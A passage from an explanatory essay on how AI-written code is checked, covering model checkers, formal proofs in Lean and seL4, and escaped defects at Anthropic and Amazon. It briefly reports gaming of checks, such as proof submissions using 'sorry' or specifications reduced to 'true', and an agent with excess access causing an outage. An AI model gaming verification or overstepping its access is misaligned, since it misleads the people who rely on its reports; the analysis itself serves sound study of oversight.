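Some evidence comes from outside programming. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on solving and checking problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning. Checkers were much less likely to reject a wrong answer if it came from a stronger model. In some settings, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. A team can't assume that paying for a stronger checker will solve the problem.

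None of these studies found a weaker checker with high enough recall to serve as the only check on a stronger model's code. A weaker checker can still be worth running as an extra source of bug reports, if it cannot change the code and its claims are tested.

### What happens when both improve

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine sets of questions, none of them about code. They measured how much accuracy would rise if a model kept answering until a checker accepted an answer. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

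Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of a different family check them. Stronger models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but they tended to be more useful as checkers of other families' answers. The gain from checking shrank as the checker's answers became more similar to the generator's.

Given that last result, a different model family may offer less protection than it does now if the leading models' errors become more alike, as the studies of multiple-choice questions suggest. Lu and colleagues tested mostly small and older models, so they can't show how far this has gone among current ones.

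Software can improve even when the checker finds a smaller share of errors. Suppose a generator makes errors in 10% of its changes and the checker catches 80% of them, so 2% of all changes contain an escaped defect. If a better generator makes errors in only 2% of its changes, but they are harder to find and the checker catches half, 1% of all changes contain an escaped defect. If the number of changes also doubled, the total number of escaped defects would stay the same.

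### What is established for each kind of error

Checkers can catch many oversights, even if they use the same model as the generator. Blain and Noiseux gave the most direct demonstration in *Broken by Default* (2026). They asked five models for security-sensitive programs and used a solver, a tool that searches for values satisfying a mathematical formula, to find inputs that trigger a fault. Many of the faults were in lines like this one, in the language C:

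```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves four bytes for each of `n` integers. If the program calculates the size in 32 bits and `n` is 1,073,741,825, the result is too large to store and wraps around to 4. The program then tries to write more than a billion integers into space for one.

The models Blain and Noiseux tested could apparently recognize most of the security faults in their own code, but did not avoid them while writing it. When each model was given its own faulty programs and asked for a security review, the models flagged 70 of 89. Six ordinary analysis tools together caught only 2 of the 90 programs in the full set. Asking the models to write secure code reduced the share of programs with vulnerabilities only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

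Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analysis tool they used, so they have an interest in showing that other methods fall short. The result of 70 out of 89 is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models would flag safe code, and Jin and Chen found that models often reject correct programs. The task was also easier than finding defects of any kind, because the review prompt told the models to look for security problems.

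For knowledge gaps, the evidence is less clear. A different model often reports errors that the first one missed, but the first might have found them in another session. In Song's best round, GPT-5.4 found 29 errors that Claude had missed, while a second Claude session added only eight to the first one's total. Claude may have gaps that GPT-5.4 doesn't share, or GPT-5.4 may be more thorough. The clearest examples come from checkers other than language models. Random programs and established compilers exposed misunderstandings of C in a compiler written by Claude agents, and fixing them didn't require anyone to know in advance what Claude had misunderstood.

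A language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text, may contain signs of an error that its answers don't reveal. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared hidden states for correct and incorrect programs and found a pattern that predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, found such a signal in a small model before it had written any code. Given a random pair of tasks, one that the model would get right and one that it would get wrong, the signal ranked them correctly about 88% of the time, compared with about 66% for the length of the request alone.

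These signals could help a team decide which programs to check most carefully, but they don't identify the defect. Di Cicco's signal may partly reflect how hard the task is. The small model also repaired its failed programs too rarely for Di Cicco to study successful repairs, so it seldom used whatever information the signal contains. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) reports that the earlier method's best accuracy was only 41% to 63%, depending on the model and benchmark, and that the method may not generalize well.

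No experiment here shows that a second model can make up for missing information. Song's comparison of reviewers with and without the original request comes closest, but withholding the request didn't clearly make any of them worse. Many of the planted errors were contradictions or false statements that a reviewer could spot in the text itself, so the result doesn't apply to a case like the charities' 60-day rule, which appears only in a document that no reviewer has.

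A second model can sometimes reveal that a request is missing information by interpreting it differently. Suppose the generator wrongly takes "after 30 days" to include day 30 in 70% of sessions, and the checker independently makes the same mistake at the same rate. In 49% of cases, both are wrong and the defect passes. In 21%, the generator is wrong and the checker objects. In another 21%, the generator is right and the checker wrongly objects. The two kinds of objection are equally common whatever the shared error rate, so a disagreement doesn't show which reading is correct, but it does give the team a good reason to ask the clerk.

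## Can mathematical proof do what tests cannot?

Tests, reviewers and second models all leave some inputs unexamined. In *formal verification*, a person or a model writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input, and another program checks the proof. Even a valid proof gives no protection against a mistake in the specification itself.

### From a specification to a checked proof

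Take the first version of `late_fee`, which charges $5 and has the wrong comparison sign. The specification must be in a formal language, where each statement has exactly one meaning. For any whole number of days $d$, the company wants:

$$d \le 30 \Rightarrow \text{fee}(d) = 0 \qquad\qquad d > 30 \Rightarrow \text{fee}(d) = 5$$

A proof has to derive both rules from the text of the program. The function has two paths, so the proof has two cases. If $d < 30$, the function returns 0, as the first rule requires. If $d \ge 30$, it returns 5, which is right only if $d > 30$, and $d$ could be exactly 30. The faulty function therefore has no valid proof, and the step that fails points to day 30. With `>` instead of `>=`, both cases can be proved, and two short arguments cover infinitely many inputs.

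The *proof checker* accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), a small core program called the *kernel* does this job. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, calls for a kernel of a few thousand lines in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), small enough for people to audit completely. Tools such as Dafny and Verus instead use an automatic solver to search for a proof, which saves work but requires people to trust a much larger program.

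### Why the checker has different blind spots

A proof checker checks each step of a proof against formal definitions, rather than learning from text or guessing what a request means. If a model writes a proof that assumes Python's `round` always rounds halves up, the step for a $50 balance fails, provided the checker's definition of `round` is right. In the earlier formula for retries, $f$ (the chance that a wrong program passes) therefore falls almost to zero. Even if an agent tries a thousand times, any program that passes will meet the formal specification.

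The specification can still contain the model's mistake. If the model takes "after 30 days" to include day 30, it will write $d \ge 30 \Rightarrow \text{fee}(d) = 5$ and then prove the faulty function correct. De Moura argues that proving makes every assumption explicit, and that wrong assumptions show up as steps nobody can prove. That is true when an assumption conflicts with the code or with another part of the specification. Here the code and the specification contain the same wrong assumption, so every step succeeds.

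Proof tools have defects too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got Lean to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Lean's logical definition of one text function returned an empty string where the compiled version returned the whole text, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. The fault was outside the kernel, in compiled code that a proof may choose to rely on. That reliance appeared in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions, so a careful user could have noticed it. Independent kernels that can check one another, several of which are listed in a Lean (2026) presentation, are a further safeguard.

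### Two requirements for sorting

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in order. This program meets the specification:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is trivial. To exclude this program, the company can also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing as often as before. Here is how four programs handle the list [3, 1, 3]:

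| Program | Output | In order? | A rearrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return an empty list | [] | Yes | No |
| Remove repeated numbers, then sort | [1, 3] | Yes | No |
| Return the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes |
| Try every arrangement until one is in order | [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes |

When a program sorts plain numbers, the two requirements allow only one possible output, but they don't limit how long the program takes to produce it. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, so a program that tries them one at a time could take 77 years at a billion per second. A program that stores all the arrangements before checking any could run out of memory. If the company sorts invoices by date, the requirements also don't determine which of two invoices with the same date comes first. Engineers can specify and prove limits on time and memory, but someone has to think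 of including them.

The slow program is still useful as a specification, because it's easy to see that its output is right. De Moura suggests that a person and a model write a simple program like this together, and that the model then writes a fast one and proves that both always give the same output.

### The record of seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified programs are much older than AI-written code. One is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some processors, they also proved that the machine code matches the C code and that one application can't change another's data without permission.

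Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports how much work the proof had taken when it was first completed in 2009. The proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, though the team thought it could repeat the work in under 10. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

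By their own account, seL4's developers have found no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use, but they have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says the proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware, hand-written assembly code and startup code are correct. The proof that secrets don't leak does not cover leaks through timing. The team still runs tests, partly to check whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

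CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source code. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) estimates that the compiler's main part took about two person-years and needed roughly six times as much verification as program.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011) tested 11 compilers with random programs from Csmith and reported more than 325 bugs. They found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in an unverified part that processes the source code first. One made the compiler treat −1 as a large positive number, much as Claude's C compiler did with −8. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of a processor omitted the maximum size of a number in one instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected the resulting programs.

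After about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found none of the errors in the compiler's verified middle part that they had found in every other compiler. This is strong evidence that the proof excluded a kind of defect that the other compilers' test suites had missed.

### Defects at the edge of a proof

*Distributed systems*, in which several computers keep copies of the same data, depend more heavily on things outside the proof, such as the network. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research prototypes and found 16 bugs:

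- 11 in the code connecting the verified part to the network and disk
- 2 in specifications
- 3 in the verification tools

Several of the 11 bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network. The proof for a system called Chapar assumed that every message arrives exactly once, but the servers sent messages in a way that can lose or duplicate them. One of the tool bugs was in a build program for another system, IronFleet. If the prover crashed, the program reported that the code had passed, even if the code contained a plainly false claim.

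One of the specification bugs resembles the empty-list problem. IronFleet had code to prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently.

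The researchers then built a tool that makes such changes at random and checks whether the proof still succeeds. This is mutation testing applied to a specification. If a mutant passes, the specification may have left out something the code does. The search could be slow, and one function took about 8,000 attempts on average.

They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the *protocols*, the rules by which the computers agree on the data. Users of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Those systems were larger and had far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable. But protocols are hard to get right, and the proofs seem to have worked there.

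### How well models write proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) measured how often models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The benchmark had 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 remained after quality checks. Models usually had five attempts and saw the error messages from each failure. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. *AlgoVeri* (2026) gave models equivalent specifications in all three languages and also found Dafny the easiest, which suggests that the choice of tasks doesn't explain the whole difference.

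AI made fast progress in 2026 on proofs about programs. In March, *WybeCoder* (2026) reported that GPT-5 had solved 64.6% of the tasks in VERINA, a Lean benchmark. By October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reported that an agent using a standard frontier model had resolved all 189 VERINA tasks and 597 of 600 statements about programs in another benchmark, NTP4VC. "Resolved" includes proving that a statement is false, so these totals are upper limits on how many the agent proved true. The two VERINA results are also hard to compare because the March study required a particular style of program. The October paper warns that several benchmarks are nearly saturated and that those for verified programming are small.

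De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". That holds for a complete proof of a good specification, but a verification pipeline needs other safeguards. Lean, for example, lets a programmer write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so Bursuc and colleagues had to screen submissions for this and other tricks.

### How well models write specifications

High scores on proofs don't show that models can write good specifications. A checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but not whether a formal statement captures what a customer wanted. Bursuc and colleagues left specification writing out of their main experiment, but VERINA also includes tasks in which the model writes the specification, and *VerifyThisBench* (2025) requires models to write the specification, program and proof together.

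Their preparation of the benchmark hints at the difficulty. They had models translate specifications between languages, then had a model compare each translation with the original, partly to catch translations that replaced a complex requirement with `true`, which every program satisfies. When people then inspected a random sample, they found a handful of specifications that still allowed trivial programs. Some had lost requirements in translation, and others came from incomplete specifications that people had written. The researchers give no rate, so this doesn't show whether models leave out requirements more often than people do.

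### A verified compression library

The most substantial AI-written example from 2026 is lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files. Kim Morrison, an engineer on the Lean team, supervised it. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months. De Moura reports that Claude needed little human guidance and had no special training in theorem proving. The main theorem states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

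The theorem is a much stronger claim than a test suite could support, but it is narrower than it sounds, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Claude's version also passed the existing test suite of zlib, the widely used library it was based on, and those tests can catch mistakes that the theorem permits.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip with fuzzers. He had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. After about 106 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the library's own code. It found one in the Lean runtime, the unverified C++ code that every Lean program relies on. A size calculation there wrapped around to a small number, as in the earlier `malloc` example. The agent also crashed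 the library with a 156-byte file that listed an enormous size for its contents, and the code that reads this size had no theorems.

Some proofs have become cheap. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a smaller project, an engineer's decoder for Zstandard, another compression format. Several models could prove four detailed properties of its main table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to prove, and the finished decoder ran ten times slower than the standard one. The engineer doubts whether proof effort will stay manageable in larger systems.

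### Will ordinary software get proofs?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring verification into mainstream software development. He argues that for most programs, defects have cost less than the proofs needed to prevent them. He estimates that the proof of the seL4 microkernel took half a person-day per line of code. If models can write proofs cheaply, companies can verify far more software, and they may no longer need people to read AI-written code. If a model invents a proof step, it does little harm because the proof checker rejects it. De Moura goes further and expects proofs to speed up development by replacing months of testing and certification. Ammann (2026) sets out a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to extend verification with AI.

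Skeptics reply that most software has no agreed specification to prove it against. In a Hacker News discussion of Kleppmann's post, *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (evakhoury, 2025), one commenter lists everyday problems that a proof wouldn't solve, including confusing screens and customers who aren't clear about what they want. Yang and colleagues wrote that even for compilers, which have a detailed language standard, many of the rules a proof would need had never been written down precisely. Antithesis, a company that sells testing, adds that formal specifications are rarely complete.

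Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification. He suggests that models could translate between formal and everyday language, and considers the risk of lost meaning manageable. But in the `late_fee` example, if a model mistranslates "after 30 days" as $d \ge 30$ and then translates that back as "after 30 days", the clerk will approve the wrong specification.

A company doesn't need a complete specification to benefit from proofs. It can prove that a program never reads past the end of a list, or that one customer's request never returns another customer's data, without specifying what every screen should do. Requirements like the first are the same for nearly all programs, so companies could reuse them. Now that proofs are easier to write, they will probably spread first to properties like these and to components with a published standard, such as compression libraries.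 For a billing rule, someone still has to determine how the contract treats day 30, which is now harder than writing the proof.

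## Which errors get past every layer, human review included?

Most companies combine ordinary tests, automated checks and human review rather than proving their software correct, and rely on each to catch what the others miss. In April 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of a defect that got past all three.

### A defect in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about the company's coding agent to three separate changes, one of which contained a defect. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic temporarily stores the processed text in a *cache* to avoid reprocessing a long conversation on every turn. If the user is away for more than an hour, the cache expires and the system has to process everything again.

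On March 26, Anthropic released a change to reduce the computation needed to resume a session left idle for an hour. The agent was supposed to clear its old reasoning once and then go back to keeping everything. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The constant clearing also made the cache useless, so the change probably increased computation. Anthropic believes the cache problem is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

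The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't explain in detail why each check missed the defect, but its nature suggests some reasons.

The faulty code would pass a unit test that simulates an idle hour, sends one message and confirms that the old reasoning is gone, because the first clearing is correct. Only a second message would expose the defect, much as only day 30 exposes the one in `late_fee`. To catch it, an end-to-end test would need a long session, a pause of more than an hour and at least two more turns.

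The defect depended on how Claude Code managed conversations, how Anthropic's servers handled requests and how the model's reasoning worked, so the changed lines alone may not have looked wrong to reviewers.

Two unrelated experiments then hid the defect from Anthropic's staff. One ran only inside the company and affected how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the defect in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version customers used.

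Nothing crashed, so the discovery came from users' reports. These were hard to interpret at first because the three changes affected different users at different times, and the result looked like ordinary variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit of 6,852 session files by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10, 15 days after the release.

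Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code, so the case is evidence about the checks but doesn't show that AI-written defects are more likely to escape them.

### Context and capability

Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the pull requests that had introduced the defect. Claude Opus 4.7 found the defect when given access to the other repositories it needed, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. If both models had the same access, the difference came from the model. Anthropic doesn't report a run of Opus 4.7 without the extra repositories, so it is less clear how much they helped. The company evidently thinks they matter, since it is now letting its reviewer read additional repositories.

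One success doesn't show how often the reviewer would catch such defects. Anthropic already knew which pull requests were faulty and which repositories to supply. It also doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

A much larger test also suggests that both the model and the context matter. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, from 98 open-source projects. A reviewer succeeded if one of its top five comments identified that bug. Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, found 71.9%. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge. The best systems in Pereira and colleagues' test found only a third, but those systems were older and could not search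 the repository.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from one large company's private repositories, where a reviewer more often needed knowledge that wasn't in the change. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models had seen the public projects in training. Reviewers also did worse on bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project, as the Claude Code defect did, and they sometimes believed a misleading comment or description. The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found.

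### The Amazon outages

Several outages at Amazon are harder to interpret, because the company and the press disagree about what part AI played.

The Financial Times reported that AI had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the newspaper about two small, "entirely foreseeable" outages in which engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem on its own. Amazon replied that there was only one AWS outage, which affected a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions. It blamed incorrectly set access permissions, a mistake it said could happen with any tool. Both explanations can be true, since an agent with too much access can do damage that a more restricted one can't. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

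Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out. Amazon called a meeting about the outages. The briefing note, quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. It also listed new uses of generative AI that did not yet have fully established safeguards. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

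Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems should have limited the damage from the engineer's mistake. That seems to understate the tool's role, since it supplied the bad advice, but the systems' failure to contain the mistake is a separate problem.

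*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, reportedly planned to have more senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon also disputes this reported remedy, saying that no such requirement exists. CNBC, which obtained internal documents, reported that Treadwell wanted "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

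These reports can't show how often AI-written defects escape. Even the briefing note listed AI as only one of several factors. If Amazon's account is right, the March error started outside the code, when a person relied on a tool that was using an old document. A test suite for the code wouldn't necessarily have checked the tool or the document.

### Can human reviewers keep up?

Mandatory review helps only if people have time for it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records from 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

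The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times over the same period, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The pull requests had also become larger, with the median rising from 35 to 61 changed lines. The company coped mainly by giving more of the work to AI reviewers:

| Pull requests with... | Earlier share | Later share |
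|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers' workload doubled and the share of reviews with comments fell by about half, so the average change probably got less attention. The table doesn't prove that reviewers became careless, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

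AI-written changes didn't save reviewers time, either. They took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, allowing for size. They went through no more rounds of revision. But a larger study by Zhong, Noei and colleagues, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, based on 278,790 review conversations.

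Many AI-written changes to public projects also get no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review, and 59% of the rest were reviewed only by AI.

These numbers look worse than they are, because projects differ in how much they review anything. In projects with both kinds of pull request, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. The content of the comments differed more. Instructions to an AI agent made up 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Telling an agent to fix a failing test is useful, but it isn't an independent check of the code.

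### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were *reverts* (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly, while the share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, because if less human review had let through many changes that broke the product immediately, reverts would probably have risen visibly.

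But a revert requires someone to notice a failure, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 40 of them (4%) contain an escaped defect, and its staff notice and revert half of those. The revert rate is 2%, and 20 defects remain. The company later merges 3,100 changes a month, 8% contain an escaped defect, and its busier staff notice and revert only a quarter of those. The 62 reverts are still 2% of changes, but 186 defects remain.

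Engineers would also be more likely to correct the sign in `late_fee` with a small new change than to revert the whole function. He and colleagues looked for such repairs over periods of 7 and 14 days and found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository. The repair of the Claude Code defect came 15 days after its release, so it would have fallen outside both periods.

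Less reassuringly, they also found that at the April 2026 level of AI use, the number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times as high as before, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have finally had time for old defects, or they may have been repairing new ones, and the data don't show which. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss production incidents and maintainability problems, and say they can't rule out a decline in quality.

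### What people miss when the checks pass

Extra review time helps only if reviewers know when to use it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

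They found and fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it, so a manager could learn little by asking whether they were sure.

Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 where they didn't. Some of that gap is presumably time spent on the repair, so it doesn't prove that slower reading would have helped.

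A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed task and the defective one. These numbers are small and come from different tasks, and most participants were not experts. Still, the pattern is worrying for a pipeline in which nearly every change passes, because reviewers would seldom see a failure.

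An AI review can also influence which parts of the code human reviewers focus on. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with deliberately inserted problems, most of them matters of code quality. The developers found a median of 50% of the problems whether they worked alone or started from a GPT-4 review, although the GPT-4 reviews already identified 42% on average.

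If GPT-4 and an unaided developer had missed problems independently, together they would have found about 71% (42% plus half of the remaining 58%). Some shortfall was likely because both may find the same easy problems, but developers given an AI review also mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone. They didn't save time either, averaging 56 minutes against 42, though that difference was not statistically significant.

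Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the automated review only after they have finished their own. This needs no new software, but it can't save reviewers time. GPT-4 is now old, and an automated review that found most of the defects would be useful even if people added little to it. In a third version of the experiment, the supposedly automated review listed every inserted problem, and the developers usually kept them all.

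The greater worry is that an automated review with no comments might persuade people that there is nothing to find. OpenAI warned of this with its own reviewer, and a developer surveyed in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) thought colleagues might assume that "the bot would have written it" if there were another issue. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, only one of GPT-4's twelve reviews reported no issues, too few to measure the effect.

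Evidence from outside programming makes it plausible that human reviewers let AI errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favorable attitude to AI.

Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. But they described much the same range of checks for both, and the survey didn't measure what they actually did. Hurried reviews today could also produce weaker reviewers later. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) proposes a theory, based on developers' own statements, that people learn to review by reviewing closely. The theory is plausible, but developers' opinions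 can't establish how large the effect is.

### Kinds of escaped defect

Defects that get through all these layers tend to be ones that nobody has a correct answer to check against, or that become apparent only later. Four kinds stand out.

**Wrong requirements.** The software does what its makers intended, but the intention was mistaken. In the first of the three changes that Anthropic traced, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code on March 4 because long periods of thinking had made the program look frozen. Its tests showed slightly less capable results and much shorter waits, as intended. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed what it called "the wrong tradeoff" on April 7. No code review could have settled this, since the question was what customers wanted. The customers or the clerk can catch such errors better than any test, but they usually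 don't review pull requests.

**Rare interactions between systems** can get past every layer because each part looks right alone and the failure occurs only in an unusual combination. In the CrowdStrike outage, the rule file and the running code were written for different numbers of input values. The Claude Code defect appeared only when a session sat idle for an hour and then continued for at least two turns, and only if the display experiment didn't suppress it.

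Combinations quickly become too numerous to test. A program with 20 on-off settings has $2^{20}$, or more than a million, possible configurations. If a team instead tests every pair of settings in each of its four on-off combinations, it has only 760 cases to cover, and one test run covers many of them. But such tests can miss a failure that requires three conditions. A reviewer who can follow the code across repositories doesn't have to try every configuration, which is a good argument for giving AI reviewers more context. Anthropic also plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

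Tests and reviewers can both miss a slow loss of maintainability. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that worked but were poorly written, which makes code harder to change later. Suppose an agent copies the $5 fee into five files. Every test passes until the company raises the fee and someone updates only four of the files. A reviewer with twice the workload has less time to object to such a patch.

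The evidence is divided on how much AI contributes to maintenance problems. He and colleagues cite an earlier study in which open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, developed faster in the short term but grew more complex in the long term. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more difficulty changing code written with AI help than code written without it. Both findings may hold, because a project can accumulate complexity for months before anyone notices, while an experiment usually covers a few tasks. The complexity also shows up as many small delays and as defects in later changes, and seldom as one dramatic incident to investigate.

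A program that trains a machine-learning model can contain a serious mistake and still run without an error message. Suppose a company trains a model to predict which customers will pay late, and the code matches each customer with the next customer's payment history. The model predicts badly, but nobody knows how accurate a correct version would have been, so the company may conclude that late payment is hard to predict. If a different mistake lets the answers used for testing into the training data, the model will look more accurate than it is, and a reviewer will have even less reason to search for a defect.

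The third change in Anthropic's account is related, but it involved a written instruction, not training code. On April 16, the company told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words and the text between its actions to 25 words, unless a task needed longer answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Engineers investigating later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

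Small declines like this are hard to detect because a model's score varies by chance. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 test tasks before a change and 77% after it. If the two runs are independent samples, the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a three-point drop could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 1,500 tasks in each run for such a drop to be twice the standard error. Running the same tasks many times reduces the noise, but it can't reveal a decline on a kind of task the evaluation leaves out.
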